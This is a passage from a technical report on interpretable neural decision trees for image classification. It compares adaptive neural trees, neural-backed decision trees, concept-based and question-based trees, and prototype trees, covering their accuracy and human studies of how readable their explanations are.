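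The easiest tree to read in the paper is one that Tanno and colleagues grew on CIFAR-10. It separates natural from man-made things, then road vehicles from other vehicles. If the tree labels a photograph "truck," a person could explain that the first router sent it to the man-made branch, the next sent it to the road vehicles, and the solver there classified it as a truck. But Tanno and colleagues picked this tree as an example because its groups were especially readable. They also show the groups as they were before refinement. After refinement, one leaf was almost unused.

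The tree does well on two of the four conditions for readability. On images, a single path closely represents the model's prediction, because most routers send an image almost entirely one way. In version A, using one path instead of all of them changes the error by only 0.01 points. On SARCOS, however, the single path was clearly worse. The tree also has few nodes, so a person can take in the whole diagram at a glance. Each router in version A has about 295,000 convolution weights, so a model with 1.4 million parameters has room for at most four of them.

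The splits are much harder to understand. Nobody can read a rule from 295,000 weights, so Tanno and colleagues infer what a router does from the classes it sends each way. Many rules could produce the same division. In photographs, animals often stand on grass and vehicles on roads, so a router that responds to green backgrounds might divide the classes much as one that responds to fur would. The difference would appear only with unusual pictures, such as a truck in a meadow, which are the cases where a person most needs to know the rule.

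Chen and colleagues report a CIFAR-10 tree whose first split put cars and trucks on one side and animals, ships and planes on the other. They suggest that planes are with the animals because aircraft designers borrowed features such as wing shape from birds. A router that detects open sky or water would explain the grouping at least as well, and the list of classes on each side isn't enough to tell which explanation, if either, is right.

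On CIFAR-100, Chen and colleagues found that the tree's branches followed appearance more than human categories. The dataset classes whales and beavers as aquatic mammals, but the tree put whales with sharks and beavers with mice, which they resemble. A label such as "mammals" on a branch could therefore mislead a reader about some of the classes in it. Neural-backed decision trees instead start from a hierarchy of classes that people can try to name.

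Even an accurate label for a split may add little to an explanation. Anyone who sees the answer "truck" already knows that the tree has put the photograph among man-made things. The path would be more informative if it conflicted with the answer, for example if a photograph went down the animal branch and the solver there predicted "truck." Such a conflict could warn a person that the prediction might be wrong, but Tanno and colleagues didn't test whether it does.

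This kind of conflict is possible because every solver can choose any of the ten classes. For the same reason, the leaves don't meet the fourth condition, that a leaf should give a definite answer. Li and colleagues argue that this also leaves the splits above the leaves without a clear task. They describe routers made from small networks as small black boxes. The solver is only a linear classifier, but its weights don't explain its choice to a person because they apply to features that have no names.

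The leaves specialize. Tanno and colleagues tested this by sending each image to the leaf to which the routers gave the lowest probability. In version A, the error rose from 8.32% to 74.28%. In version C, it rose from 9.34% to 97.52%, which is worse than the 90% expected from guessing among ten classes. This can happen because a solver that has learned mainly from trucks and cars tends to call a cat a truck or a car.

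This result confirms that the routers' choices affect the prediction, but a leaf can also predict badly because few examples reached it during refinement and it learned very little. Either way, a person can't tell from a high error at the wrong leaf what the router based its choice on.

Tanno and colleagues caution that a hierarchy that makes sense to people isn't necessarily the best one for a task. They write that the method's important ability is learning when to share features and when to separate them. They didn't run a study with people, so there is no evidence on whether seeing the tree helps anyone predict its answers or catch its mistakes.

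According to the later paper *Combinatorial Routing for Neural Trees*, a tree's routing is limited when the features that feed the prediction also determine the route directly. In its account, adaptive neural trees and SeBoW avoid this problem by giving the routing decision its own small network. But this network adds another set of unnamed features that a reader would have to understand.

### Later tests

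Chen and colleagues, who were presenting a competing method, made the fullest later comparison. They measured speed and training time themselves but copied the CIFAR-10 accuracies from the original paper, so their study doesn't independently confirm those figures.

Chen and colleagues also built a larger adaptive neural tree for CIFAR-100. It reached 65.81% accuracy, compared with 72.28% for ResNet-18 and 72.70% for VGG-13. The tree had 4.2 million parameters, while ResNet-18 had 11.2 million and VGG-13 had 28.7 million. But their own method, SeBoW, reached 74.59% with the same number of parameters as the adaptive neural tree, so size alone doesn't explain the gap. As competitors, they may not have found the best modules or settings for the older method, although the result does agree with their argument that greedy growth scales poorly.

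The larger tree also had hardly any branches. One path used as many parameters as the whole model, to the nearest 0.1 million, and following only that path reduced accuracy by just 0.1 points. Tanno and colleagues published their code in May 2019 and, as of March 2024, had last changed it in July 2019.

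## Neural-backed decision trees: a tree in place of the last layer

An adaptive neural tree learns its features and its branches at the same time. Wan and colleagues avoided this by starting from a trained network, in work presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2021. Their neural-backed decision tree keeps the network's backbone (every layer before the final classifier) and replaces the last layer with a tree. On CIFAR-10 it was 97.55% accurate, compared with 97.62% for the original network. The best adaptive neural tree, built from much simpler layers, reached 93.28%.

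### How class weights become a tree

The last layer of an ordinary classifier holds one list of weights for each class. The score of class k is the weighted sum ⟨w_k, x⟩, where w_k is the list of weights for class k and x is the list of features the backbone computes from an image. The network predicts the class with the highest score. Two classes with similar weights get similar scores on most images, which makes them easy to confuse.

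The method builds the tree from these weights:

1. Scale each class's weights to length 1, so that only their direction counts.
2. Put every class in a group of its own, merge the two most similar groups, and repeat until one group is left. The merges form a binary tree whose leaves are the classes. Wan and colleagues call it the induced hierarchy.
3. Give each inner node the average of the weights of all the classes below it.
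4. For a new image, compute a score ⟨n, x⟩ for each child of a node, where n is the child's weights, and convert the scores into branch probabilities that sum to one.
5. Choose the leaf with the largest path probability.

A tree for ten classes has nine splits, and a tree for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet has 999. Each leaf stands for exactly one class, so the leaves are much easier to read than the solvers of an adaptive neural tree. Each split is oblique and uses all of the backbone's features. ResNet-18, one of the networks Wan and colleagues used, has 512 features.

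Averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the weighted sums, so a node's score is the average score of the classes below it. Anyone with the network's ordinary class scores can compute the whole tree from them without running the network again.

### A plane in the animal branch

Suppose a tree has four classes, with cat and dog under one node and truck and plane under the other. The network gives a photograph of a plane these invented scores:

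| | Cat | Dog | Truck | Plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class score | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.33 | 3.27 |
| Probability from the ordinary last layer | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| Path probability in the tree | 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275 | 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275 | 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.0225 | 0.45 × 0.95 = 0.4275 |

The animals have an average score of 2.00 and the vehicles 1.80, so the root assigns a probability of 0.55 to the animal branch and 0.45 to the vehicle branch. The photograph looks nothing like a truck, and the truck's low score pulls down the vehicle average. Hard routing follows the animal branch and ends at "cat" or "dog," each with a path probability of 0.275. Soft routing compares all four leaves and correctly picks "plane," which is on the vehicle branch.

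Wan and colleagues use soft routing so that a confident later split can correct an uncertain mistake near the root. But a person who follows the most likely branch at every split reads "animal," just as one can reach the wrong leaf in Frosst and Hinton's soft tree. The path to the model's actual answer would read "vehicle (45%), plane (95%)," and a reader has to notice that it includes a branch the model rated as less likely.

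On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the tree built on a large network called WideResNet was 67.72% accurate with soft routing and 64.39% with hard routing, so the two must have given different answers on at least 3.3% of the images. On CIFAR-10 their accuracy was the same.

### Training the network to suit the tree

Building the tree from a trained network without further training works badly when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 was 75.92% accurate, but its tree reached only 61.93%. Ordinary training optimizes the network to separate individual classes, but not groups of classes.

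Wan and colleagues therefore train the network further, or again from the start, with an additional term called the tree supervision loss:

L = β · (−log p_network(y)) + ω · (−log p_tree(y)).

Here y is the correct class, p_network(y) is its probability from the ordinary last layer, and p_tree(y) is its path probability. During training, the weight ω grows from zero and β shrinks. The tree loss starts with no weight because it does more harm than good when the class weights are still close to random.

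In the plane example, the extra term changes how gradient descent treats the truck's score. Under the ordinary loss, "truck" is a wrong answer, so gradient descent lowers its score a little (the derivative is +0.03). Under the tree loss, the derivative is −0.23, so gradient descent raises the score, which lifts the average for vehicles and corrects the mistake at the root. Repeated over many photographs, this pushes the backbone toward features that planes and trucks share and that cats and dogs lack.

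With this loss, the ResNet-18 tree's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 61.93% to 77.09%, slightly above the original network's. A constant weight instead of the gradual schedule gave only 74.92%. Hierarchical softmax, an older method that adds up a separate loss for each split on the correct path, gave 74.09%. For a single image, both losses contain the same terms, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. They can differ only in how training weights those terms, and the schedule probably accounts for most of the advantage that Wan and colleagues report.

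The need for retraining limits what the tree can explain. A hospital that already uses an image classifier can't convert it to see how it has been making decisions, because the accurate tree belongs to a new network with different weights.

### Accuracy against the same network

| Dataset and backbone | Original network | Tree, soft routing | Tree, hard routing | Retrained network with its ordinary last layer |
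|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 97.62% | 97.55% | 97.55% | Not reported |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 82.09% | 82.97% | 82.21% | 82.87% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 75.92% | 77.09% | 74.29% | 76.96% |
| Tiny ImageNet, WideResNet | 67.65% | 67.72% | 64.39% | 68.51% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 64.13% | 64.23% | 61.60% | 66.55% |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet | 77.23% | 76.60% | Not reported | Not reported |

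(For ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, the paper gives the soft tree's accuracy as 64.23% in one place and 63.77% in another.)

This tree comes closer to the accuracy of a strong network on photographs than any earlier tree in this report. But its small gains over the original network come from the new training, which also improves the ordinary last layer. The last column gives the fairer comparison because both models share a backbone. On CIFAR-100 the soft tree loses no accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it loses 0.8 points with WideResNet and 2.3 points with ResNet-18. Hard routing, which lets a person follow a single path, loses 4 to 5 points there.

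Wan and colleagues also write that their tree beats the strongest earlier tree-based method, Network of Experts, by 15 points on ImageNet. Most of that lead comes from the backbone. Network of Experts reached 61.29% with AlexNet, a 2012 network that scored 56.55% on its own. The neural-backed tree reached almost the same accuracy, 61.26%, with ResNet-18, which scored 60.76% on its own. The tree's small loss relative to the same network, 0.6 points with EfficientNet, matters more than its lead over trees with weaker features.

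### Ordinary and oblique trees on the same features

A simpler idea is to put the backbone's features in a table, with one row per image and one column per feature, and grow an ordinary decision tree on it. With ResNet-18's features, this works on CIFAR-10, where the tree reached 93.97% accuracy. On CIFAR-100 it reached 64.45%, more than 11 points below the network, and on Tiny ImageNet it reached 52.09%, 12 points below.

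Axis-aligned splits aren't sufficient even with good features. A network's last layer combines hundreds of features to compute each class score, and training shapes the features for that use. A split on a single feature discards most of the information.

Oblique splits should help, but the oblique search that Murthy and colleagues developed in the 1990s did far worse, with 38.67% on CIFAR-100 and 15.63% on Tiny ImageNet. The search seems to be at fault. *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov, 2021) used a newer method, tree alternating optimization, which fixes the shape of the tree and improves one split at a time while keeping the others unchanged. For each training image that reaches a split, the method checks which branch would lead to the better answer. It then fits a linear classifier to send the images down those branches, with a penalty that drives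 many of the weights to zero. Splits whose weights all become zero disappear, so the tree shrinks.

Hada and colleagues fitted such trees to features from VGG16, a convolutional network, for 16 ImageNet classes. The network had a test error of 6.79%, and a tree with 39 nodes had 7.90%, about 35 more mistakes on 3,200 test images, even though every split was hard and the backbone had no extra training. These classes, which include goldfish, lion and school bus, are much easier to tell apart than the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, so the result doesn't show that the method would match a neural-backed tree there.

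A tree with one leaf per class had an error of 9.56%. Its 15 splits used 408 of the 8,192 features, an average of at least 27 per split. Even with so few features, a person can't state what a split tests, because the features have no names.

### What the name of a node tells a reader

The neural-backed tree has the same problem, since each of its splits uses every feature of the backbone. Wan and colleagues name the nodes afterward with WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific. Each node gets the most specific term that covers all the classes below it, so a node above cat and dog is named "mammal."

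The naming procedure uses only the list of classes below the node, not the weights or any images. It would name a random grouping too, though more vaguely. It fails where classes share a look or a setting but not a category. Wan and colleagues found nodes that group pencils with wires, apparently because both are cylindrical, and fish with boats, because both appear in water. In *Making decision trees accurate again* (2020), a plain-language account of the method, Wan, Dunlap and colleagues report that they could name every node for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 but only some of the nodes for ImageNet.

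The paper on neural-backed decision trees treats a node's name as a hypothesis and tests it on classes the network never saw in training. If the root really separates animals from vehicles, it should send an elephant to the animal side. In a CIFAR-10 tree built on WideResNet, the root sent between 80% and 95% of the images from these classes to the expected side.

The test gave weaker results with ResNet-18 and a wider range of Tiny ImageNet classes:

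| Split, by its WordNet name | Unseen classes | Original network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or vehicle | 71 | 66.08% | 74.79% |
| Placental or vertebrate | 36 | 45.50% | 54.89% |
| Carnivore or ungulate (hoofed animal) | 19 | 51.37% | 67.78% |
| Motor vehicle or craft | 9 | 69.33% | 77.78% |

Wan and colleagues present these numbers as evidence that the tree generalizes better than the network, by up to 16 points. They scored the network by checking whether its predicted class belonged to the right group. On the lower splits, the network can predict a class in neither group, such as truck for a zebra, while the tree has to choose one of the two. Part of the gain may come from this difference.

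The tree's own accuracy matters more to a reader. A name that fits the split's behavior on 55% of new images is barely better than chance. The options in "placental or vertebrate" also overlap, because every placental mammal is a vertebrate.

Wan and colleagues also ran photographs of seashores, which are neither animals nor vehicles, through the CIFAR-10 tree. 88% of them went to a group that they describe as vehicles with a blue context, and most ended at "ship," although the photographs contained no ships. The split that separates ships from animals evidently responds to water as well as to the object. A reader could not tell this from the labels "animal" and "vehicle," and it became apparent only in the test with new images.

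### What people did with the explanations

Unlike the designers of earlier neural trees, Wan and colleagues tested their explanations on people, using a ResNet-18 tree trained on CIFAR-10. They compared the tree's decision path with a saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the network's prediction.

One survey tested whether people could spot the model's mistakes. Participants saw three images and had to pick the one the model had misclassified, without seeing its final answer. They were right in 87 of 600 responses when shown saliency maps, and in 237 when shown the tree's path, such as "animal (90%), mammal (95%)."

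Random guessing would have found about 200, so the tree's result is only modestly better than chance. Most of the threefold difference comes from how badly people did with saliency maps. If the maps had merely been uninformative, people would have scored around 200, so a score of 87 suggests that the maps led them away from the misclassified image.

The survey's design also put the tree at a disadvantage. About 37% of the tree's errors happen at the last split, between two single classes, and the survey hid that step. If the same share applied to the images in the survey, and people guessed in those cases, they found about 43% of the mistakes visible in the path. But hiding the final answer also made the task artificial, because a person who sees a clear picture of a dog labeled "truck" needs no explanation to know that something went wrong.

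In another survey, participants classified images so blurred that they were right only 27.2% of the time without help. Wan and colleagues then showed them two conflicting predictions, one from the tree with its path and one from the original network with its saliency map. Each model was right on 30% of the images, and both were wrong on the other 40%. Accuracy rose to 42.5%. Of the 600 responses, 312 (52%) agreed with the tree and 167 (28%) with the network.

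Wan and colleagues interpret this as greater trust in the tree, but it may equally be over-reliance. The tree was no more accurate than the network on these images, so nothing justified following it almost twice as often. It was right in about 180 cases, so at least 132 of the 312 responses that followed it repeated a wrong answer. People may find a path made of familiar words more persuasive than a heat map of a blurred image.

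A further survey supports the same conclusion. When the two models agreed on an answer, 65.9% of the 374 people who expressed a preference chose the tree's explanation over the saliency map. The figure rose to 73.5% on images where that shared answer was wrong, although an explanation that helps people validate predictions should lose some of its appeal when the prediction is false. The increase fits the finding of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues that people who could see inside a model corrected its large mistakes less.

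The tree may be more useful for cleaning up data. If an image contains two objects, such as two different animals, one split on the path can be close to even while all the others are above 96% certain. Wan and colleagues searched ImageNet for this pattern. About half of the examples they show contain two objects that could each justify a label, whereas a similar search using the plain network's uncertainty found many unambiguous images. They show only a handful of pictures, but the search relies on the certainty of each split, which a single class probability doesn't provide.

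### Do accuracy and interpretability rise together?

Wan and colleagues claim that their tree preserves both accuracy and interpretability. They also argue that a more accurate network yields a more interpretable tree. As evidence, they compare two CIFAR-10 hierarchies. The one from WideResNet, which has 97.62% accuracy, separates all the animals from all the vehicles, while the one from a smaller ResNet with 93.64% accuracy groups frog, cat and airplane together.

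Two networks are too few to establish a trend. The grouping of the classes improved, but the features behind each split stayed as opaque as before. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues argue that users' behavior, rather than modelers' intuition, should determine what counts as interpretable. By that standard, looking sensible to its designers is not enough to make a hierarchy interpretable.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could understand the features themselves. They showed 377 people examples of what activates a feature in one of six image models, then asked them to click where the feature would respond in a new picture or to describe it in words. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy did not have more understandable features. The correlation was negative (−0.48 for the clicking task), but with only six models it could easily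 be due to chance. DINOv2, the model whose features people described with the most confidence, came last in the clicking task.

One of their results partly supports Wan and colleagues. Features were easier to understand in models whose measures of broad similarity matched people's judgments, such as that a buffalo is more like a spider than like grass. A sensible hierarchy of classes may therefore go along with clearer features, but high accuracy doesn't guarantee either.

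There is also reason to expect very long training to make the hierarchy worse. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) reports that when a network trains long past the point of fitting its data, its class weights move toward equal angles from one another. If every class were equally far from every other, the clustering would have no closer pairs to group, and tiny accidental differences would decide which classes merge. Wan and colleagues' networks had evidently not reached that point, because hierarchies from fully trained weights gave better trees (77.09% on CIFAR-100) than hierarchies from partly trained ones (76.04% at best). Whether longer training would make the tree worse is untested.

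The clustering has also been used where no person needs to read the result. *HCL-FF* (2026) uses the same procedure to group classes for training a different kind of network, where only the effect on accuracy matters.

### Putting names inside the splits

A more direct way to deal with opaque features is to base each split on named traits. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) does this with CLIP, a model that converts images and phrases into comparable lists of numbers. The method clusters the classes by their average image and has a language model propose visual traits such as "whisker pads" or "pointed ears." Each node keeps a small set of these traits, measures how well the image matches each one, and uses a weighted sum of the matches to compute the branch probabilities.

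Their experiments separate the cost of the tree from the cost of readable inputs:

| Model on the same CLIP features | CIFAR-10 | Human actions | Bird species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear layer | 94.75% | 94.52% | 72.40% |
| Tree without named traits | 94.67% | 93.73% | 72.14% |
| Tree with named traits | 92.26% | 85.44% | 65.79% |

The tree without traits resembles a neural-backed tree, except that it learns separate weights for every node. It loses less than one point of accuracy on each dataset, and the backbone needs no retraining. Restricting the splits to named traits loses another 2 to 8 points. This is the clearest evidence so far that branching itself reduces accuracy very little and that most of the loss comes from requiring meaningful inputs.

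The names are still not fully reliable. For a photograph of a kingfisher, the model gave weight to "orange streaks" that were not in the picture. When Wang and Paschke replaced the traits with random dictionary phrases, the tree still classified 76.46% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and a comparable model without a tree classified 89.20% correctly. Much of the accuracy can therefore come from numbers unrelated to the words attached to them. The tree reduces this problem because each prediction uses about 7 phrases instead of 57.

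They also compared ways of building the hierarchy. On CIFAR-10, random grouping of the classes gave 90.82% accuracy, grouping by class weights, as Wan and colleagues do, gave 91.00%, and grouping by average image gave 92.26%. On birds, grouping by class weights did best, at 66.24%, almost 6 points above random grouping. So with few classes, a tree can be accurate even if its groups are arbitrary. Their main comparison also used only four inner nodes, even for 200 bird species. Each node there has about 50 branches on average, so a reader gets little of the step-by-step narrowing that makes a tree attractive.

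### Splits that are plain questions

Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues (2026), in *MYOPIA*, went further and made every split a question in ordinary English. A language model drafted the trees and people corrected them. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, answered one question at a time, and each answer determined the next question. These trees meet all four conditions for readability: each image follows a single path, anyone can understand the splits, the trees are modest in size (the whole CIFAR-10 tree has nine questions), and each leaf holds one class.

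The trees were also less accurate than asking the model directly for the class, in all 12 combinations of four datasets and three models. None of the three models was current by late 2026. With the tree, the accuracy of GPT-4o, the best of the three, fell from 87.9% to 76.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 91.5% to 34.6% on handwritten digits.

Errors that build up along the path explain much of the CIFAR-10 result. In a small sample, GPT-4o answered about 92% of the individual questions correctly, and a path has between three and four questions. If mistakes are independent, the chance of answering every question on a path correctly is roughly 0.92^3.4, or 75%. The models often had the knowledge to answer correctly. When Mesabah and colleagues gave GPT-4o the name of the class instead of the picture, it answered 88% of the questions correctly on average across the datasets, compared with 79% from the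 picture.

The neural-backed tree loses almost no accuracy on the same ten classes with hard routing, because Wan and colleagues base its splits on distinctions the network already makes well and then train the network to make them better. The question trees instead use questions a person would ask, whether or not the model can answer them. Mesabah and colleagues suggest soft routing or backtracking, which would let the model recover from an early mistake, but a single path would then no longer explain the answer.

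## Prototype trees: splits shown as image patches

The splits in neural-backed trees are accurate but have unreliable names, and models often get the clear splits in the question trees wrong. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) uses pictures instead of words. Each inner node of its ProtoTree stores a prototype, a list of numbers that represents a small part of an image, such as a red throat. An image goes right if it contains a similar part and left otherwise. Each node displays its prototype as a patch from a training photograph, so a person can follow a path by comparing pictures. One path to "scarlet tanager" requires a red chest and a black wing but no black stripe near the eye.

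### How a patch decides the route

The backbone, a convolutional network called ResNet-50, turns a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. In the version for birds, each cell holds 256 numbers, and so does each prototype. The router measures the distance from the prototype q to all 49 cells, keeps the closest cell z*, and sends the image right with probability

p = exp(−‖z* − q‖).

A distance of 0.1 gives a probability of 0.90, a distance of 0.69 gives 0.5, and a distance of 2 gives 0.14. The router searches the whole grid, so it can match a beak anywhere in the picture. A tree on raw pixels would need separate splits for each position.

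With hard routing, each split is axis-aligned because it tests only the similarity to one prototype against a threshold of 0.5. But an opaque network still computes that similarity.

The exponential also helps training. The slope of p with respect to the distance has the same size as p, so training can still correct a split that wrongly gives a 99% probability that a part is present, unlike an equally confident split in Frosst and Hinton's tree. However, ProtoTree's training signal fades for images that contain nothing like the prototype.

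The idea of prototype patches comes from ProtoPNet, a 2019 network developed by Cynthia Rudin and others. It learns ten prototypes for each class, or 2,000 for 200 bird species, and adds up an image's weighted similarities to them instead of using a tree. A tree needs far fewer prototypes because different species can share one, and the absence of a part can also count as evidence.

### Training the tree and making it readable

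Training starts with a pretrained backbone and a complete tree of a chosen height h, which has 2ʰ leaves and 2ʰ − 1 prototypes. Routing is soft, and gradient descent adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together. Each leaf holds a class distribution that is the same for every input. Gradient descent trained these distributions poorly, so Nauta and colleagues adapted the leaf update from deep neural decision forests. The original update needs an extra pass through the training data, but ProtoTree updates the leaves a little after each small batch, using predictions it has already computed, which roughly halves the training time.

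By the end of training, most leaves either strongly favor one class or give all classes nearly the same probability. With 200 species, a leaf of the second kind gives each about 0.5%. Pruning removes every leaf whose highest probability is at most 1%, along with the split above it, which is no longer needed. For a bird tree of height 9, this reduces the number of prototypes from 511 to about 202 and lowers accuracy by only 0.01 points.

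The method then replaces each prototype with the closest cell from a training image whose class the node can still lead to. The average distance between a prototype and its replacement is 0.002, which changes a routing probability by at most about 0.2% of its value. After the replacement, the router uses the displayed patch's own numbers. The patch can still mislead, because those numbers also depend on the surrounding parts of the photograph.

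The tree can switch to hard routing with almost no loss of accuracy. Taking the answer from the leaf with the highest path probability gives the same class as the soft tree for 99.9% of the bird photographs. Following the likelier branch at every split gives the same class for 98.7% and lowers accuracy from 82.20% to 82.07%. A path contains 8.3 prototypes on average and never more than nine.

The starting height matters mainly when it is too small:

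| Height | Prototypes before pruning | Prototypes left (birds) | Accuracy, birds | Accuracy, cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 127 | 41.8% | 53.8% |
| 8 | 255 | 200 | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| 9 | 511 | 202 | 82.2% | 85.6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 203 | 82.0% | 86.1% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 207 | 82.4% | 86.6% |

A tree of height 7 has 128 leaves, so if each leaf can predict only one species, at least 72 of the 200 species are never predicted. Above height 8, pruning removes nearly all the additional prototypes.

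### Accuracy on birds and cars

Nauta and colleagues tested ProtoTree on photographs of 200 bird species and 196 types of car. Telling similar species apart is harder than sorting cats from trucks and often depends on small visible parts, so prototypes suit the task.

| Model | Birds | Cars | Prototypes (birds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 86.1% | 2,000 |
| ProtoTree | 82.2% | 86.6% | 202 |
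| Three ProtoPNets | 84.8% | 91.4% | 6,000 |
| Three ProtoTrees | 86.6% | 90.3% | 605 |
| Five ProtoTrees | 87.2% | 91.5% | 1,008 |
| Best opaque network at the same image size | 87.5% | 93.8% | None |

A single tree trails the best opaque network by 5.3 points on birds and 7.2 points on cars, where it makes more than twice as many errors. Five trees together almost close the gap on birds, but a reader then has to follow as many as 45 prototypes and combine five answers. These results suggest that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, whose existence Nauta and colleagues question, is real but smaller than people feared.

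ProtoTree's lead over ProtoPNet is also uncertain. ProtoPNet's results come from a smaller backbone, ResNet-34, and ProtoTree's backbone for birds was pretrained on a large collection of plant and animal photographs. On cars, where ProtoTree's backbone had only the usual ImageNet pretraining, the lead is half a percentage point. The paper gives no result for the same ResNet-50 with an ordinary last layer, so it doesn't show how much the tree itself reduces accuracy.

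Unlike the routers of an adaptive neural tree, the patches can show what a split responds to. One ProtoTree separated gray catbirds from black terns by a green leaf, because the training photographs usually showed terns against sky or water. Anyone who sees that patch can tell that the model relies on the background. Other patches are ambiguous. In the path for a tree swallow, one prototype might have matched the bird's white chest or the curved branch it sat on. Nauta and colleagues found that prototypes near the root were sometimes harder to understand than those near the leaves, probably because a single patch there has to divide many species into two groups.

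### What people could do with the patches

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested ProtoTree and three other methods on people. They ran 19 studies, each with 50 participants recruited online. Most of the studies used bird images and hid the species names, so participants had to rely on the explanations rather than what they already knew.

In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With ProtoTree, they accepted 66.0% of the correct predictions and 62.8% of the incorrect ones. The explanations made people inclined to agree but barely helped them notice mistakes. With ProtoPNet, the gap was larger, as participants accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the incorrect ones.

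In the second task, participants had to pick the correct class from four options. A full ProtoTree had overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so Kim and colleagues showed the model's choices up to the last two splits. Participants then judged whether each of the two remaining prototypes was present in the photograph, which led them to one of four leaves. They reached the correct leaf 33.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. If the two judgments are independent, they got each split right about 58% of the time.

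Participants scored higher with the other methods, including 54.5% with ProtoPNet and 71.2% with GradCAM, which adds a heat map to an ordinary network. But in those studies they compared four complete explanations instead of making the last two decisions of a tree, so the scores aren't a fair ranking of the methods.

People seem to have trouble with the model's similarity scores, not with the tree structure. When Kim and colleagues gave participants a simple decision tree and asked whether its predictions were correct, the participants were right 86.5% of the time. But their similarity ratings had almost no relationship to ProtoTree's scores, with a correlation of 0.06.

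That number may exaggerate the mismatch. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one path from the study, and every score on that path lies between 0.960 and 0.993. If most of the rated matches had such similar scores, the correlation would be low even if people agreed with the model about which parts were present. But the 33.8% result also points to a mismatch, and it doesn't depend on small differences in scores. The participants weren't bird experts, who might have done better.

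Across all the studies, participants still wanted explanations. They said a model without explanations would have to be 6.2 points more accurate for them to prefer it in low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk ones. By that standard, they would accept ProtoTree's 5.3-point loss in accuracy on birds, even though its explanations had hardly helped them.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticized HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale and for showing misleading rectangles. Their own study outlined the region that had actually produced the match and let people accept or reject it. Participants found 89.56% of ProtoTree's prototypes understandable but judged only 34.97% of the matches between a prototype and a new image to be similar. The best of the seven methods reached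 42.98% on the second question. This better design confirmed HIVE's main finding and showed more exactly that people can usually see what is in the patch but not why the model found it in the new photograph.

### Why matching patches can look different

Two patches match if their lists of numbers are close. Training makes those numbers useful for telling classes apart, but ProtoTree's loss doesn't require patches with close lists to look alike to a person. The numbers can also encode details that people don't notice.

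Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, demonstrated this with ProtoPNet, which compares patches in much the same way. They applied strong JPEG compression, which leaves faint traces, to the photographs of half the bird species, and trained the network on these together with the uncompressed photographs of the other half. When they tested it on uncompressed photographs of the first half, the similarity scores fell sharply, although the two versions looked almost the same to people. The network had partly learned to recognize the compression, and its explanations did not reveal this. Scans from different hospital machines could cause the same problem. In another experiment, changes too small for a person to see made the network match a prototype of a bird's head to a bird's stomach, while the predicted species stayed correct.

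Prototypes can be misleading even with more recent backbones. Baniecki and Biecek showed in *Birds look like cars* (2025) that a prototype model built on a vision transformer can classify birds with 85% accuracy while displaying pieces of cars as its prototypes.

### Attempts to close the gap

One remedy is to say in words which visual property made a patch match its prototype. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, change one property of a photograph at a time (hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture) and measure how far its similarity to the prototype falls. In an invented example, if the similarity fell from 5.0 to 4.8 after a change of hue but to 2.0 after a change of texture, the match would depend mostly on texture. In one of their real examples, a green patch from a spotted catbird matched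 a bird of a different color. The analysis showed that the dotted pattern mattered and the hue did not, though a person would probably have looked for something green. They tested the method on ProtoPNet and designed it to work with ProtoTree too.

In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) show several patches for each prototype. Their prototype is a ball in feature space rather than a point, and every training patch inside the ball counts as an equally good match. If all the patches are the same shade of blue but differ in shape, a reader can infer that the prototype stands for the color. Accuracy stayed about the same when they tested the method on three flat prototype models, but they didn't test it on a tree.

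Other methods change the training. PIP-Net (Nauta et al., 2023) trains on two altered copies of each picture and rewards the network for giving the same parts similar numbers in both. This discourages it from relying on details that the alterations destroy. Hoffmann and colleagues found that similar measures made ProtoPNet more robust but less accurate.

Elhadri and colleagues reviewed 53 papers on prototype models from 2019 to 2025 and concluded that the gap between learned and human similarity remains unresolved. They note that even with several patches, the reader has to guess what the patches have in common.

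### Transformers and named concepts

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and computes each patch's features using information from all the others. *ViT-NeT* (2022) passes these features to a neural tree. *ProtoPFormer* (2022) objects that this approach uses the transformer only to extract features and gets most of its interpretability from a tree with many extra parameters. In *ViTree* (2024), Lao, Liu and colleagues criticize prototypes as an indirect form of explanation and use a tree that sends each image down a single path. A stronger backbone can improve accuracy, but it doesn't explain what a patch means.

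Some recent work therefore goes back to describing features in words. *Hierarchical Vision Transformer with Prototypes for Interpretable Medical Image Classification* (2025) predicts named attributes of a medical image and shows a prototype for each, along with the region that supports it. Readers can tell from the name what the prototype is supposed to show. However, this model has a fixed hierarchy rather than a decision tree.

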